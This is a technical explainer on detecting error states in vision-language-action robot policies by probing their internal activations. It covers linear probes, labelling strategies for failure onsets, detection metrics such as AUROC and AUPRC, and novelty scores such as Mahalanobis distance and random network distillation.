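# Probing the internal activations of learned control policies to detect error states

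## What is monitored: policies, activations and error states

A learned control policy is a neural network that turns observations into actions, for example camera images into the movements of a robot arm. Engineers train the network to imitate recorded human demonstrations, or to collect reward by trial and error, instead of programming its behavior by hand. Such policies make mistakes, often without outward warning, and a growing body of research tries to detect them from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained on the activations to predict whether something has gone wrong, while the policy itself is left unchanged.

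Most of this research concerns robot arms that move household objects, and most of the policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists factors that can disrupt these policies: the shape, position and appearance of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and incidental features of the scene. Designers can foresee only some of the resulting failures.

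### From a camera image to a movement

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that controls a robot arm from instructions such as "put the pot on the stove", and several of the monitoring studies use this policy or a successor. At each control step, the policy receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the arm's joints. An image encoder converts each image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each the same length as the vectors that represent words. The vectors for image patches and instruction words then form one sequence, and each position in the sequence is called a token.

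The sequence passes through the policy's backbone, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that has learned general knowledge from images and text on the internet. Each layer computes an update for every token's vector, partly from the vectors of other tokens, and adds it to that token's vector. After a few layers, the vector for the patch that shows the pot's handle can therefore also hold information about the instruction or the stove.

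A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, produces the movement. It starts with random numbers in place of the next 50 actions and corrects them in ten rounds. In each round it computes a direction v from the current numbers A and the observation, then updates A ← A + 0.1·v. The result is an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that the policy outputs together. At 50 actions per second, a chunk of 50 covers one second. Robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before the policy takes in new images and computes another.

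Other VLAs differ in their backbones and output stages, which determine where a monitor can take its measurements. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy with a 7-billion-parameter language model as its backbone, which at first output a single seven-number action as discrete tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced that output stage with one that produces continuous numbers. The more recent model in *π*0.6* (2025) keeps the split into backbone and action expert and enlarges them to 4 billion and 860 million parameters, respectively.

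A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or the time limit. Researchers collect many rollouts in simulation, often using LIBERO. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 manipulation tasks in four suites, and each task has a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. A rollout succeeds once the simulator detects that all the task's goal conditions are met, for instance that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. Current policies still fail often on these tasks. On the ten long tasks of the LIBERO-10 suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of rollouts and π0 in 85.2%, according to *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure classifier for VLAs.

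### Activations and the linear probe

An activation is the vector that a layer of the network produces for a given input. At each control step, every layer of a VLA's backbone produces one activation per token, and every layer of its action expert produces one per future action in each round of correction. In π0, a single layer of the action expert produces 500 vectors per control step. A probe usually needs one vector of fixed length, so researchers pool them. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a layer. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages separately over the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages of 2,048 numbers into one vector of 6,144. Both methods lose detail, since a pot handle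 that fills two image patches contributes little to an average over hundreds.

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. For example, if an activation has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and training has produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1.7, then w·h = 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.7. Adding b gives 1.0, so the score is sigmoid(1.0), or about 0.73. If the third number in h falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the sum drops to −0.2 and the score to 0.45. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score rises as the activation moves along it.

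To train the probe, one labels activations 1 for an error and 0 for normal behaviour, then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. During a new rollout, the monitor computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score first reaches a chosen threshold. As Podolinsky and colleagues point out, a failure score does not have to be a probability in the strict sense, so a score of 0.73 need not mean a 73% chance of failure. Many monitors replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, sometimes one with a memory of earlier steps. The probe of Podolinsky and colleagues has 6.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same vector would have 6,145. A bigger probe can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses, but it can also do more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the policy represents the error in a simple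 form.

Linear probes began as a way of studying image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate probe to the output of each layer, without letting the probes influence the network. Each probe used the formula softmax(Wh + b), which extends the one above to more than two classes. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers cannot add information about the image, but they rearrange the information already present until a weighted sum can extract it. A linear probe can therefore fail at a layer where the information is present but has not yet been rearranged in this way.

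Alain and Bengio noted that one can train a probe on any label to test whether a given part of a network holds information about that factor. Researchers applied this idea to language models. *LPASS* (2025) mentions probes for hallucination and general knowledge, and *SAFE* drew on classifiers that use a language model's hidden states to separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones. In robotics, error detectors had often used their own image encoders. In *AED* (2024), Yeh, Hung and colleagues argued for using the policy's features instead, because these already contain knowledge of the task, and built the detector PrObe on them.

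### Why read the inside of the policy

A monitor could also watch the camera images or the policy's output actions, but one reason to use activations is the information they contain. Interpretability researchers had already decoded the pose of the robot's hand, the state of objects and the phase of the task from the backbones of VLAs. Bhardwaj and colleagues build on this work with a linear probe, trained only on successful demonstrations, that estimates what fraction of the task remains. If the pot usually reaches the stove after ten seconds, the estimate should be about 0.2 after eight. An estimate of 0.7 at that point suggests that the arm is stuck at the grasp.

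In one LIBERO rollout shown in *SAFE*, the policy's activations resembled those of successful runs until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into a region shared by failures from other tasks. This pattern appeared in a two-dimensional plot of much longer vectors, and the same kind of plot showed no clear separation between successes and failures with a real arm and more varied tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) gives another reason to monitor activations, since they can leave their normal range while successive action chunks still agree with each other. An example would be an arm that smoothly carries out a placing movement with an empty gripper.

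A policy may fail to correct a mistake even when its activations contain signs of it. Black and colleagues give part of the reason when they explain their choice of training data. High-quality demonstrations rarely include mistakes, so training on them alone does not teach recovery. The network may then contain information about a slipped pot although training never tied that information to a corrective movement. A successful probe therefore establishes only that the information is available at that layer, not that the policy acts on it.

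The other advantage of probing is that it adds little computation, because the policy already computes its activations in order to act. In *SAFE*, the probe took less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of π0's own computing time. By comparison, sampling ten action chunks instead of one to check whether they agreed made π0 take 1.52 times as long. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that their probe runs between 5 and 20,000 times faster than monitors that use a separate large model. However, a probe requires access to the network's internals and fits only one network. *SAFE* needed separate detectors for two versions of the same policy, trained on different robots, because their internal features differed.

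### Unusual states, error states and failed tasks

A probe might warn about three things that are easily confused, though each can occur without the other two. An anomalous state is unlike those in the reference data, whether or not it is harmful. An error state is one in which behaviour has departed from what the task or demonstration requires. Yeh and colleagues define behaviour errors similarly, as states that deviate from the demonstrated behaviour. A failed task is an outcome of the whole rollout.

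| What happens | Anomalous state | Error state | Failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tablecloth covers the table; the arm places the pot as usual | yes | no | no |
| The gripper closes just beside the handle, rises empty, tries again and succeeds | no | yes | no |
| The arm does everything right, but the time limit expires with the pot just above the stove | no | no | yes |
| The pot slips and rolls off the table, out of reach | yes | yes | yes |

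Any robot that leaves the laboratory will routinely encounter unfamiliar but harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth. A detector trained only on normal states will treat a normal state in a new room as an outlier because the background and objects are new to it, as Yeh and colleagues observe. Agia likewise notes that differences in what a robot observes do not always lead to failure. A VLA is meant to follow new instructions in new places, so an alarm triggered by everything unfamiliar would go off much of the time.

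Missed grasps pose the opposite problem because they look normal. When a gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the handle, the image closely resembles hundreds in the training data, and the frames just before and after the miss hardly differ. Yeh and colleagues count this lack of visible change among the main difficulties of error detection. *SAFE* shows two simulated policies that missed their grasp and still went on to the placing movement. A monitor that checks for unusual images gets little evidence of such a miss, although the rollout will fail unless the policy tries again.

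The distinction between error and failure matters for training data. If a pot falls in the last two seconds of a rollout, the whole rollout is labelled "failed", even though the policy behaved correctly for nearly all of it. A successful rollout may also contain a fumble that the policy corrected.

### Measuring a detector on ten rollouts

Suppose a probe has monitored ten rollouts of a policy trying to put the pot on the stove, four of which failed. An alarm at any step counts as an alarm for the whole rollout, so only each rollout's highest score matters. The highest scores were 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35 for the failed rollouts, and 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for the successful ones.

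The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts on which the detector raises an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of failures that the detector catches, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. All three depend on the threshold.

| Alarm at or above | Failures caught | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
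| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Counting false alarms by rollout is a strict standard. A detector with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt about 39% of successful 50-step rollouts.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case (here, a failed rollout) scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ten rollouts form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failure and one success. The failures at 0.95 and 0.80 outscore all six successes, the one at 0.60 outscores five, and the one at 0.35 outscores four. The failure therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

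AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision changes as one lowers the threshold to catch more failures. A common way to compute it is to average the precision measured each time the threshold catches another failure. Here the values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, and their average is 0.85. A detector that assigns scores at random would have an AUPRC near the share of failures in the data, here 0.4.

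Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how rare failures are. With ten times as many successful rollouts and the same spread of scores, there would be 60 successes and still four failures. AUROC would remain 0.875, and the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.50 would remain one in six. But that threshold would now produce ten false alarms for three correct ones, and AUPRC would drop to 0.60. Test sets with equal numbers of successes and failures, which are common in this field, don't reveal this problem.

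A detector's score also depends on whether each case is a whole rollout or a single time step. Bhardwaj and colleagues report AUROC for both, and the two differ for the same detector. Their rollout figures, from six simulated tasks, show the problem with confusing anomalies with errors. Two monitors that score the novelty of the camera image reached 0.88 and 0.87 when trained on all six tasks, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on tasks left out of their training. Part of the fall may be due to training on three tasks instead of six in that test. A novelty score computed on the policy's own activations also fell, from 0.90 to 0.63, while a classifier trained on labelled failures fell only from 0.93 to 0.90.

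## Defining an error and labelling the data

### Where failed rollouts come from

Training a classifier on labelled failures requires failed rollouts. The simplest way to get them is to run the policy many times and keep the attempts that fail. Weaker policies such as OpenVLA produce many failures this way, and *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) simply recorded 500 rollouts per policy on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks.

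Researchers may have to make tasks harder to collect enough failures from stronger policies. Podolinsky and colleagues worked with π0.5, a successor of π0, and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. Both rarely failed on the original LIBERO tasks, so the researchers used objects to block part of the main camera's view in half of the LIBERO-10 rollouts. Even then, π0.5 failed in only 110 of 500 rollouts. Most of the failures came from LIBERO-X, a benchmark with several levels of unfamiliar conditions, where GR00T failed in 1,258 of 2,180 rollouts. In total, 1,537 of the 3,180 simulated rollouts failed. However, if most failures come from scenes with a blocked camera, a probe can score well just by recognising that the camera is blocked.

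Failures collected this way also come without a record of when the mistake happened. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem by staging failures in simulation. They studied few-shot imitation policies, which receive a few demonstrations of a task in a new environment and must then carry it out there. For training, they built 322 environments that they fully controlled and for which they had an optimal policy, a controller that already solves the task. They ran this policy and intervened at a critical moment, such as just as the gripper should grasp a mug. Because they caused the error, they knew the exact frame at which it began and could label every frame of the rollout. They could also produce as many failures as successes.

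The recordings show an optimal policy, but the detector will later monitor a trained one that moves somewhat differently. A detector trained on the raw recordings would react to every small difference and raise too many false alarms. Yeh and colleagues therefore altered the recordings, a step they call rollout augmentation. They went through each sampled rollout frame by frame and, at random, kept the frame (probability 0.3), dropped it (0.3), swapped it (0.2) or copied it (0.2), always together with its label. Frames 1 to 6 might become 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 6. Dropping frames makes the robot seem faster, copying them makes it seem slower, and swapping them makes its movement jerky.

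In Yeh and colleagues' tests of three policies on placing a mug in a bowl, the benefit of augmentation varied widely between detectors. Augmentation raised the AUROC and AUPRC of two detectors with memory and their own image encoders by 0.6% to 25%. For PrObe, their detector built on the policy's own features, the scores changed by −1.5% to +3.7%. Augmentation may matter less for a probe on activations than for a detector that learns from images, but a single task is weak evidence for this.

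Staged failures also cover only the mistakes that someone thought to stage. Yeh and colleagues list two or three possible errors per task. For moving a glass of water, these are failing to pick it up, spilling drops and missing the coaster. None of their lists includes the robot stalling, which made up 12% to 30% of the failures in each set of rollouts that Podolinsky and colleagues collected. *FailureGen* (2026) describes a newer source, failure data generated with world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. Someone still has to find the mistakes in the generated videos, as with a policy's own failures.

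### What counts as an error

Detecting errors requires a definition of an error, and definitions differ. Yeh and colleagues define an error as a deviation from the demonstrated behaviour, so what counts as an error depends on the demonstrations. In one experiment, they supplied demonstrations in which the demonstrator missed a button at first and pressed it on the second try. It is unclear whether a policy's first miss is still an error given these demonstrations.

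Ma and colleagues instead count a time step as failing when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress towards the task, for example because it has missed the object, stands idle or moves unpredictably. Annotators go through each rollout frame by frame and mark the first clear deviation. If the robot recovers and completes the task, they also mark the time of recovery, and only the steps in between count as failing. If the rollout ultimately fails, every step from the first deviation onwards counts as failing.

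Podolinsky and colleagues look for an error onset only in failed rollouts. They define the onset as the earliest point when the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the point when a human operator would take over.

Suppose a gripper misses the pot at second 4, grasps it at second 7, carries it correctly and drops it beside the stove at second 12, and the pot rolls out of reach. Ma and colleagues would date the failure from second 4, so the five seconds of correct carrying would also count as failing. Podolinsky and colleagues would date it from second 12. If the pot lands safely on the stove instead, Ma and colleagues would still label seconds 4 to 7 as an error, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues would label the whole rollout as normal. An alarm at second 5 of that successful rollout would be correct under the first rule and a false positive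 under the second.

*FailPatch* (2026) instructs a vision-language model to accept a success as reliable only if it contains no failed grasp, collision, long stall or retry. For failed rollouts, the model must mark the earliest visible wrong action, not the moment when failure becomes irreversible. For example, an arm that reaches for the wrong pot has already made a mistake, but it may still be able to turn back for several seconds.

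### Labelling whole rollouts or single time steps

The labels that are easiest to produce do not mark when the error began. *SAFE* labelled every step of a failed rollout "failing", which requires only the outcome that the simulator already reports. Many of those labels misdescribe what the robot is doing. In the LIBERO-10 rollouts of π0.5 that Podolinsky and colleagues labelled, placement failures began after 15.2 seconds on average, and the time limit was 25.9 seconds. If a rollout fails at that average time and runs to the limit, nearly 60% of its steps come before the mistake.

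Ma and colleagues argue that this noise blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour, so that alarms come too early or too late. But labelling every step by hand is slow, and FailureSpot is their attempt to train a detector with few such labels. They first train the detector without human labels, using a rough score computed from the policy's actions. This score rises when successive action chunks are inconsistent or the movements are large. They then run the detector on the unlabelled rollouts and pick those on which its scores are, on average, the most uncertain (closest to 0.5). Human annotators label only these rollouts, and the detector is trained further on their labels.

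Ma and colleagues set an annotation budget of 15% but describe it in two ways. It would be 22 or 23 rollouts as a share of all rollouts from the three tasks used for training, or 13 or 14 as a share of the training rollouts alone. They tested on 350 rollouts per policy from the other seven tasks and measured AUROC over single time steps. Each detector in the table is a small feed-forward network on the policy's activations. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens.

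| Training labels | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-rollout labels, as in *SAFE* | 0.766 | 0.819 | 0.647 |
| Timestamp labels only, same 15% budget | 0.618 | 0.786 | 0.380 |
| FailureSpot | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.630 |

FailureSpot improved results a lot on π0, a little on π0-FAST and not at all on OpenVLA. As the middle row shows, using only a few precisely labelled rollouts gave worse results than using crude labels on all the training rollouts, for all three policies. Precise labels therefore helped only when combined with the earlier training and the selection of rollouts.

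Ma and colleagues also tested these two ingredients separately. On π0, the detector trained only on the action-based score reached 0.307, far below chance, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. During these repeats, successive chunks agree well and the score stays low. Further training on randomly chosen annotated rollouts raised the result to 0.783, and training on the most uncertain ones raised it to 0.905. On OpenVLA, randomly chosen rollouts gave a slightly better result than the most uncertain ones, 0.639 against 0.630.

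### Four labelling strategies on one rollout

Podolinsky and colleagues instead wanted their probe, VLA-TuG, to raise an alarm before the mistake, while there is still time to prevent it. They compared four strategies for labelling a failed rollout. All four label every step of a successful rollout 0. Two of the strategies use a window of w steps before the failure. The table shows all four for a ten-step rollout that fails at step 7, with w = 2. A dash means that the step is not used in training.

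| Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Post-onset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Onset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Pre-onset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |

*SAFE* uses the trajectory strategy. Ma and colleagues' rule would label steps 1 to 6 with 0 and steps 7 to 10 with 1, which is closest to post-onset labelling without the window. In the actual experiments, the window lasted about 2.4 seconds, or six steps for GR00T on LIBERO. Onset and pre-onset labelling leave out the steps after the failure instead of labelling them 0, because labelling an obviously failed state as a success would give the probe contradictory examples.

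VLA-TuG uses pre-onset labels. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that a probe trained on activations recorded after a failure learns to recognise rollouts that have already failed, when it needs to recognise those that are about to fail. For example, an empty gripper hovering over the stove is easy to recognise, but it appears only after the grasp has failed.

Pre-onset labels mark steps 1 to 6 as failing before anything has gone wrong, and Ma and colleagues criticise whole-rollout labels for the same reason. Pre-onset labels make more sense as a forecast. If ten rollouts pass through indistinguishable states at step 2 and four of them later fail, the score that best fits the labels is 0.4, ignoring any class-balancing weights. The probe learns how often such states lead to failure. Under Ma and colleagues' rule, the best score at step 2 would be 0, since no error has occurred.

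To compare the strategies, Podolinsky and colleagues measured the percentage of failures the probe caught at or before onset, averaged over false-positive rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100. The table shows results on unseen tasks. Its last three columns come from GR00T on LIBERO-X, where the test used new tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or a skill absent from training.

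| Strategy | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 52.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Post-onset | 50.2 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Onset | 45.4 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Pre-onset | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |

On LIBERO-X, the alternatives scored 24% to 50% lower than pre-onset labelling, averaged over seen and unseen tasks. Comparing trajectory with pre-onset labelling is the fairest test of the reasoning, because the two differ only in the steps after the failure. Leaving those steps out made little difference on new tasks but added 17.4 points on new skills. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, leaving them out lowered the score, but the difference means little because the pre-onset result had a standard deviation of about 21 points across data splits.

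Under this measure, an alarm one step after the onset counts as a miss, so a probe trained mostly on steps after the onset would do badly even if it recognised every error. Comparing onset and pre-onset labels avoids this problem because both stop at the failure, and pre-onset labels still scored 13.5 points higher on new skills. The ablation doesn't test how well a score describes the robot's state at each step, which is what Ma and colleagues measured. Pre-onset labels have the better evidence for stopping a robot before it drops something, but labels like those of Ma and colleagues are better suited to finding the moment of the mistake in a recording.

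A probe trained to forecast failure can learn to detect a rollout's circumstances, such as a difficult task or a blocked camera, instead of anything about the policy's behaviour. Before any mistake occurs, rollouts that will fail and rollouts that will succeed may differ only in those circumstances.

### The cost and reliability of automatic labels

Three of the four strategies need an onset for every failed rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to find the onsets by processing each failed rollout's video in three passes. The first pass returned a rough failure time and one of ten failure types, such as "wrong object" or "grasp failure". The second used a slowed clip around that time to pick a single frame. The third described what the robot was doing in each three-second window. This cost about one cent per failed rollout and less than $50 for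 the whole project.

At that price, labels are no longer the bottleneck, but their accuracy is uncertain. Podolinsky and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They did test how much their results depend on the exact onset by moving every failure time one or two seconds later and rescoring the same alarms. A two-second shift raised VLA-TuG's score on the unseen LIBERO-X tasks by 2.1 to 2.4 points but didn't change its rank among the detectors. On the real robot, VLA-TuG had led by less than one point, and a one-second shift removed that lead. They did not retrain the probe on the shifted labels. Because they delayed every onset by the same amount, the test can't show what happens if the labelling model places some onsets far too early and others far too late.

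For *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), four machine-learning researchers reviewed the onsets that GPT-5.2 had assigned to 76 failed rollouts. They agreed with 90.7% of the onsets, and all four agreed on three quarters of the rollouts. However, they saw the model's answer marked in the video and only had to accept or reject it, with small offsets allowed. People who had to find the onset themselves would probably agree with the model less often.

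It is easier to tell whether a rollout failed than when it went wrong. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), outcome labels made from video matched the outcome recorded by the simulator in 99.8% of a sample. For *RoboLineage* (2026), two experts independently labelled 500 rollouts and agreed on the outcome in 97% of cases, but on the phase in which the failure occurred in only 91%. A phase such as "grasping" can last several seconds, so agreement on the exact frame is presumably lower. None of these checks measured how many seconds apart two people would place the onset of the same failure.

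Some projects therefore keep people in the process. In *FailureGen*, several language-model workers propose and review event times, and a human handles the cases they cannot settle. However, a single annotator produced all 756 records for *FailPoint-X* (2026), so agreement between annotators cannot be estimated.

### Failures without a clear onset

Disagreement is hardest to avoid when a rollout contains no distinct mistake. For example, an arm may do everything right but run out of time just above the stove. The same movements would have succeeded with a few more seconds, so no frame marks where the behaviour went wrong.

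Podolinsky and colleagues place the onset in such a rollout at its end. Pre-onset labels then mark every step as failing, as trajectory labels do, and any alarm counts as early. Onset labels mark only the last 2.4 seconds as failing, although the robot's behaviour doesn't change there. These cases make up between 0.2% and 2.7% of failures, depending on the policy and dataset, which is too few to affect the results much.

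Robots that get stuck are a bigger problem. Getting stuck was the most common type of failure on LIBERO-10, accounting for 24.5% of π0.5's failures and 30.2% of GR00T's. The onset is then the moment when a human operator would take over, which depends on the operator's patience. A gripper that hovers over a handle for one second may be lining up its grasp, and after ten seconds it is clearly stuck, but one person might step in after three seconds and another after six. The annotator for *FailPoint-X* instead marked an interval, usually meant to span 10 to 40 frames, and could add a flag to indicate that no single frame shows the event.

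## Detecting unusual activations without examples of failure

All the labelling methods above need failed rollouts. Collecting them is risky when a robot handles hot pans or works next to people, because each failure may injure someone or break something. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that even where failures are harmless, collecting all the relevant kinds is hard. They show six ways one policy fails to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slips out of the gripper early or late, ends up tilted in one of three ways, or never leaves the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others.

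Successful behaviour is easier to record than failure, and an imitation policy already comes with successful demonstrations. A novelty detector learns the policy's normal activations and scores each new activation by how much it differs from them. This approach suits policies whose failures are rare, dangerous, expensive to collect or hard to foresee.

This approach can also work with little data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) trained and calibrated its detector, FIPER, on 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real one. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* needed 20 successful rollouts to set its threshold on real tasks, but it also requires the data used to fine-tune the policy, which developers don't always release.

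### Distance from normal activations

The simplest novelty score is the distance between a new activation and the average of the normal ones. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and ordinary distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new activation, μ is the mean of the normal activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. If an activation has only two numbers, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, the formula becomes d = √(h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25).

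| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | √(9/4) = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(2.25/0.25) = 3 |

The second activation is closer to the mean but twice as anomalous, because the second number rarely strays that far.

The covariance matrix also accounts for numbers that usually rise and fall together. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the activation (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 3.16. Each number is ordinary on its own, but the combination (1, −1) is rare.

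*VLA-FAIL* applies this distance to activations from the last layer of the action expert, just before a linear layer turns each vector into an action. The detector always uses the same random starting numbers for the action expert and takes the activations from the first round of correction, so that variation in those numbers doesn't affect the score. It keeps a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the action chunk, and its score is the largest squared distance across positions. In a real kitchen task with X-VLA, a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, using separate statistics for each position raised AUPRC from 0.67 to 1.00.

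A single mean works badly when normal activations form separate groups. For example, a policy may grasp a pot from the left about as often as from the right, with one number in its activations near −2 for one grasp and near 2 for the other. A value of 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 0 because it lies near the mean, even though it never occurs in normal behaviour. A nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far a new activation is from the most similar stored one. In this example, that distance is about 2.

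Storing and searching every normal activation takes memory and time. Xu et al. and Römer et al. therefore tested PCA-kmeans, which needs less of both. It compresses the normal activations to the directions in which they vary most, groups them into clusters, and measures how far a new activation is from the nearest cluster centre. *SAFE* also used distance scores as baselines for its trained classifier.

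### Scores from trained networks

Random network distillation (RND) uses prediction error as a sign of novelty. It involves two networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given activation. The second learns to copy that output, and it trains only on activations from successful behaviour. The novelty score is the distance between their outputs:

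score(h) = ‖f(h) − g(h)‖

with g as the fixed network and f as the copy. As a simple example, suppose that g(x) = x² and that f can only be a straight line. If the normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best copy is f(x) = x − 1/6. At the normal input 0.5, the outputs are 0.25 and 0.33, so the score is 0.08. At the unfamiliar input 3, the outputs are 9 and 2.83, and the score is 6.17.

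Real networks can learn curves, but training does not ensure that the copy matches the fixed network on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues gave the copy six layers and the fixed network four, so that the copy could match the fixed network on normal data. If the copy generalised perfectly, it would match the fixed network everywhere, and the score could not distinguish unusual inputs from normal ones.

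Xu and colleagues' LogpZO uses a flow model, as π0's action expert does, but the model turns observations into noise rather than noise into actions. Training pairs each normal observation O with random noise Z, picks a point on the straight line between them, and teaches the network to output the direction Z − O at that point. Following the network's directions from a new observation leads to a noise vector Z_O. This vector should be typical noise if the observation is familiar and improbably far from zero if it is not, so the score is its squared length, ‖Z_O‖².

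In practice, Xu and colleagues cover the whole path in one step, Z_O = O + f(O, 0), where f(O, 0) is the network's output at the start of the path. Because the training noise is random and averages zero, the best possible output at the start is −O, which makes Z_O zero for every familiar observation. A Z_O far from zero then mainly shows that the network predicts badly on this input, so the one-step score is closer to RND than to an estimate of probability.

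### How well novelty scores detect failures

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a system that can combine different scores with a threshold calibrated on successful rollouts. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a pair of robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Most scores used image features from the policy's own encoder along with the robot's state.

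Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes on which it raises no alarm. Random alarms would give 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a score before seeing how it performs.

With a flow-matching policy in simulation, LogpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, RND in 10 and PCA-kmeans in 3. LogpZO often raised alarms at a recognisable moment, such as when the nut slipped from the gripper. However, Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, instead of the images.

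*VLA-FAIL* offers a more direct comparison, because it applied three scores to the same last-layer activations on six real tasks.

| Average AUPRC | Mahalanobis distance | RND | LogpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The averages were close, but LogpZO's results varied more between tasks. The Mahalanobis distance took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for LogpZO. The choice of activations mattered much more than the choice of score. When RND used π0.5's activations from all rounds of correction with fresh random noise, its AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

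### Novelty is not failure

The main objection to all these scores is that an unusual state is not necessarily an error state, and a generalist policy encounters unusual states often. Suppose a household robot makes 60 attempts in scenes that contain something new and succeeds in 54 of them. A detector that flags anything new would raise 54 false alarms and 6 correct ones.

Xu and colleagues' tests on real robots show that this is a practical problem. In the folding task, they crumpled the towel at the start and put a blue spatula next to it. In the cleaning task, they gave the robot a green towel for the spill, although the training data contained only white and grey ones. The flow-matching policy still succeeded in 58% of folding rollouts and 76% of cleaning rollouts. But with thresholds set under familiar conditions, most detectors did worse, and some raised an alarm on nearly every successful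 rollout. A simulated camera bump that moved the view by 10 centimetres during the rollout had a much smaller effect.

Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successes in new conditions were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. An operator who only wants a folded towel would still consider alarms on those successes false. Recalibrating the threshold on successful rollouts from the new conditions improved the results. For the crumpled towel, this took 17 rollouts, which a robot that enters a new kitchen every day can't collect in advance.

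A common reply to the objection is that novelty is better measured in the policy's activations than in the raw images, because the policy has learned to ignore much of what is irrelevant to the task. To test this, Römer and colleagues separated benign novelty from failure by comparing successful rollouts in changed conditions with failed rollouts in familiar ones. A score that only measures novelty should be higher for the successes. RND on the policy's image embeddings gave the failures clearly higher scores on average, and the gap was larger than for LogpZO or PCA-kmeans.

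However, the individual values behind these averages overlap a lot. Used alone as a detector, RND reached a balanced accuracy of only 67% over five tasks. PCA-kmeans raised false alarms on 76% of the successful rollouts. Bhardwaj and colleagues' activation-based novelty score also did badly on tasks it wasn't trained on.

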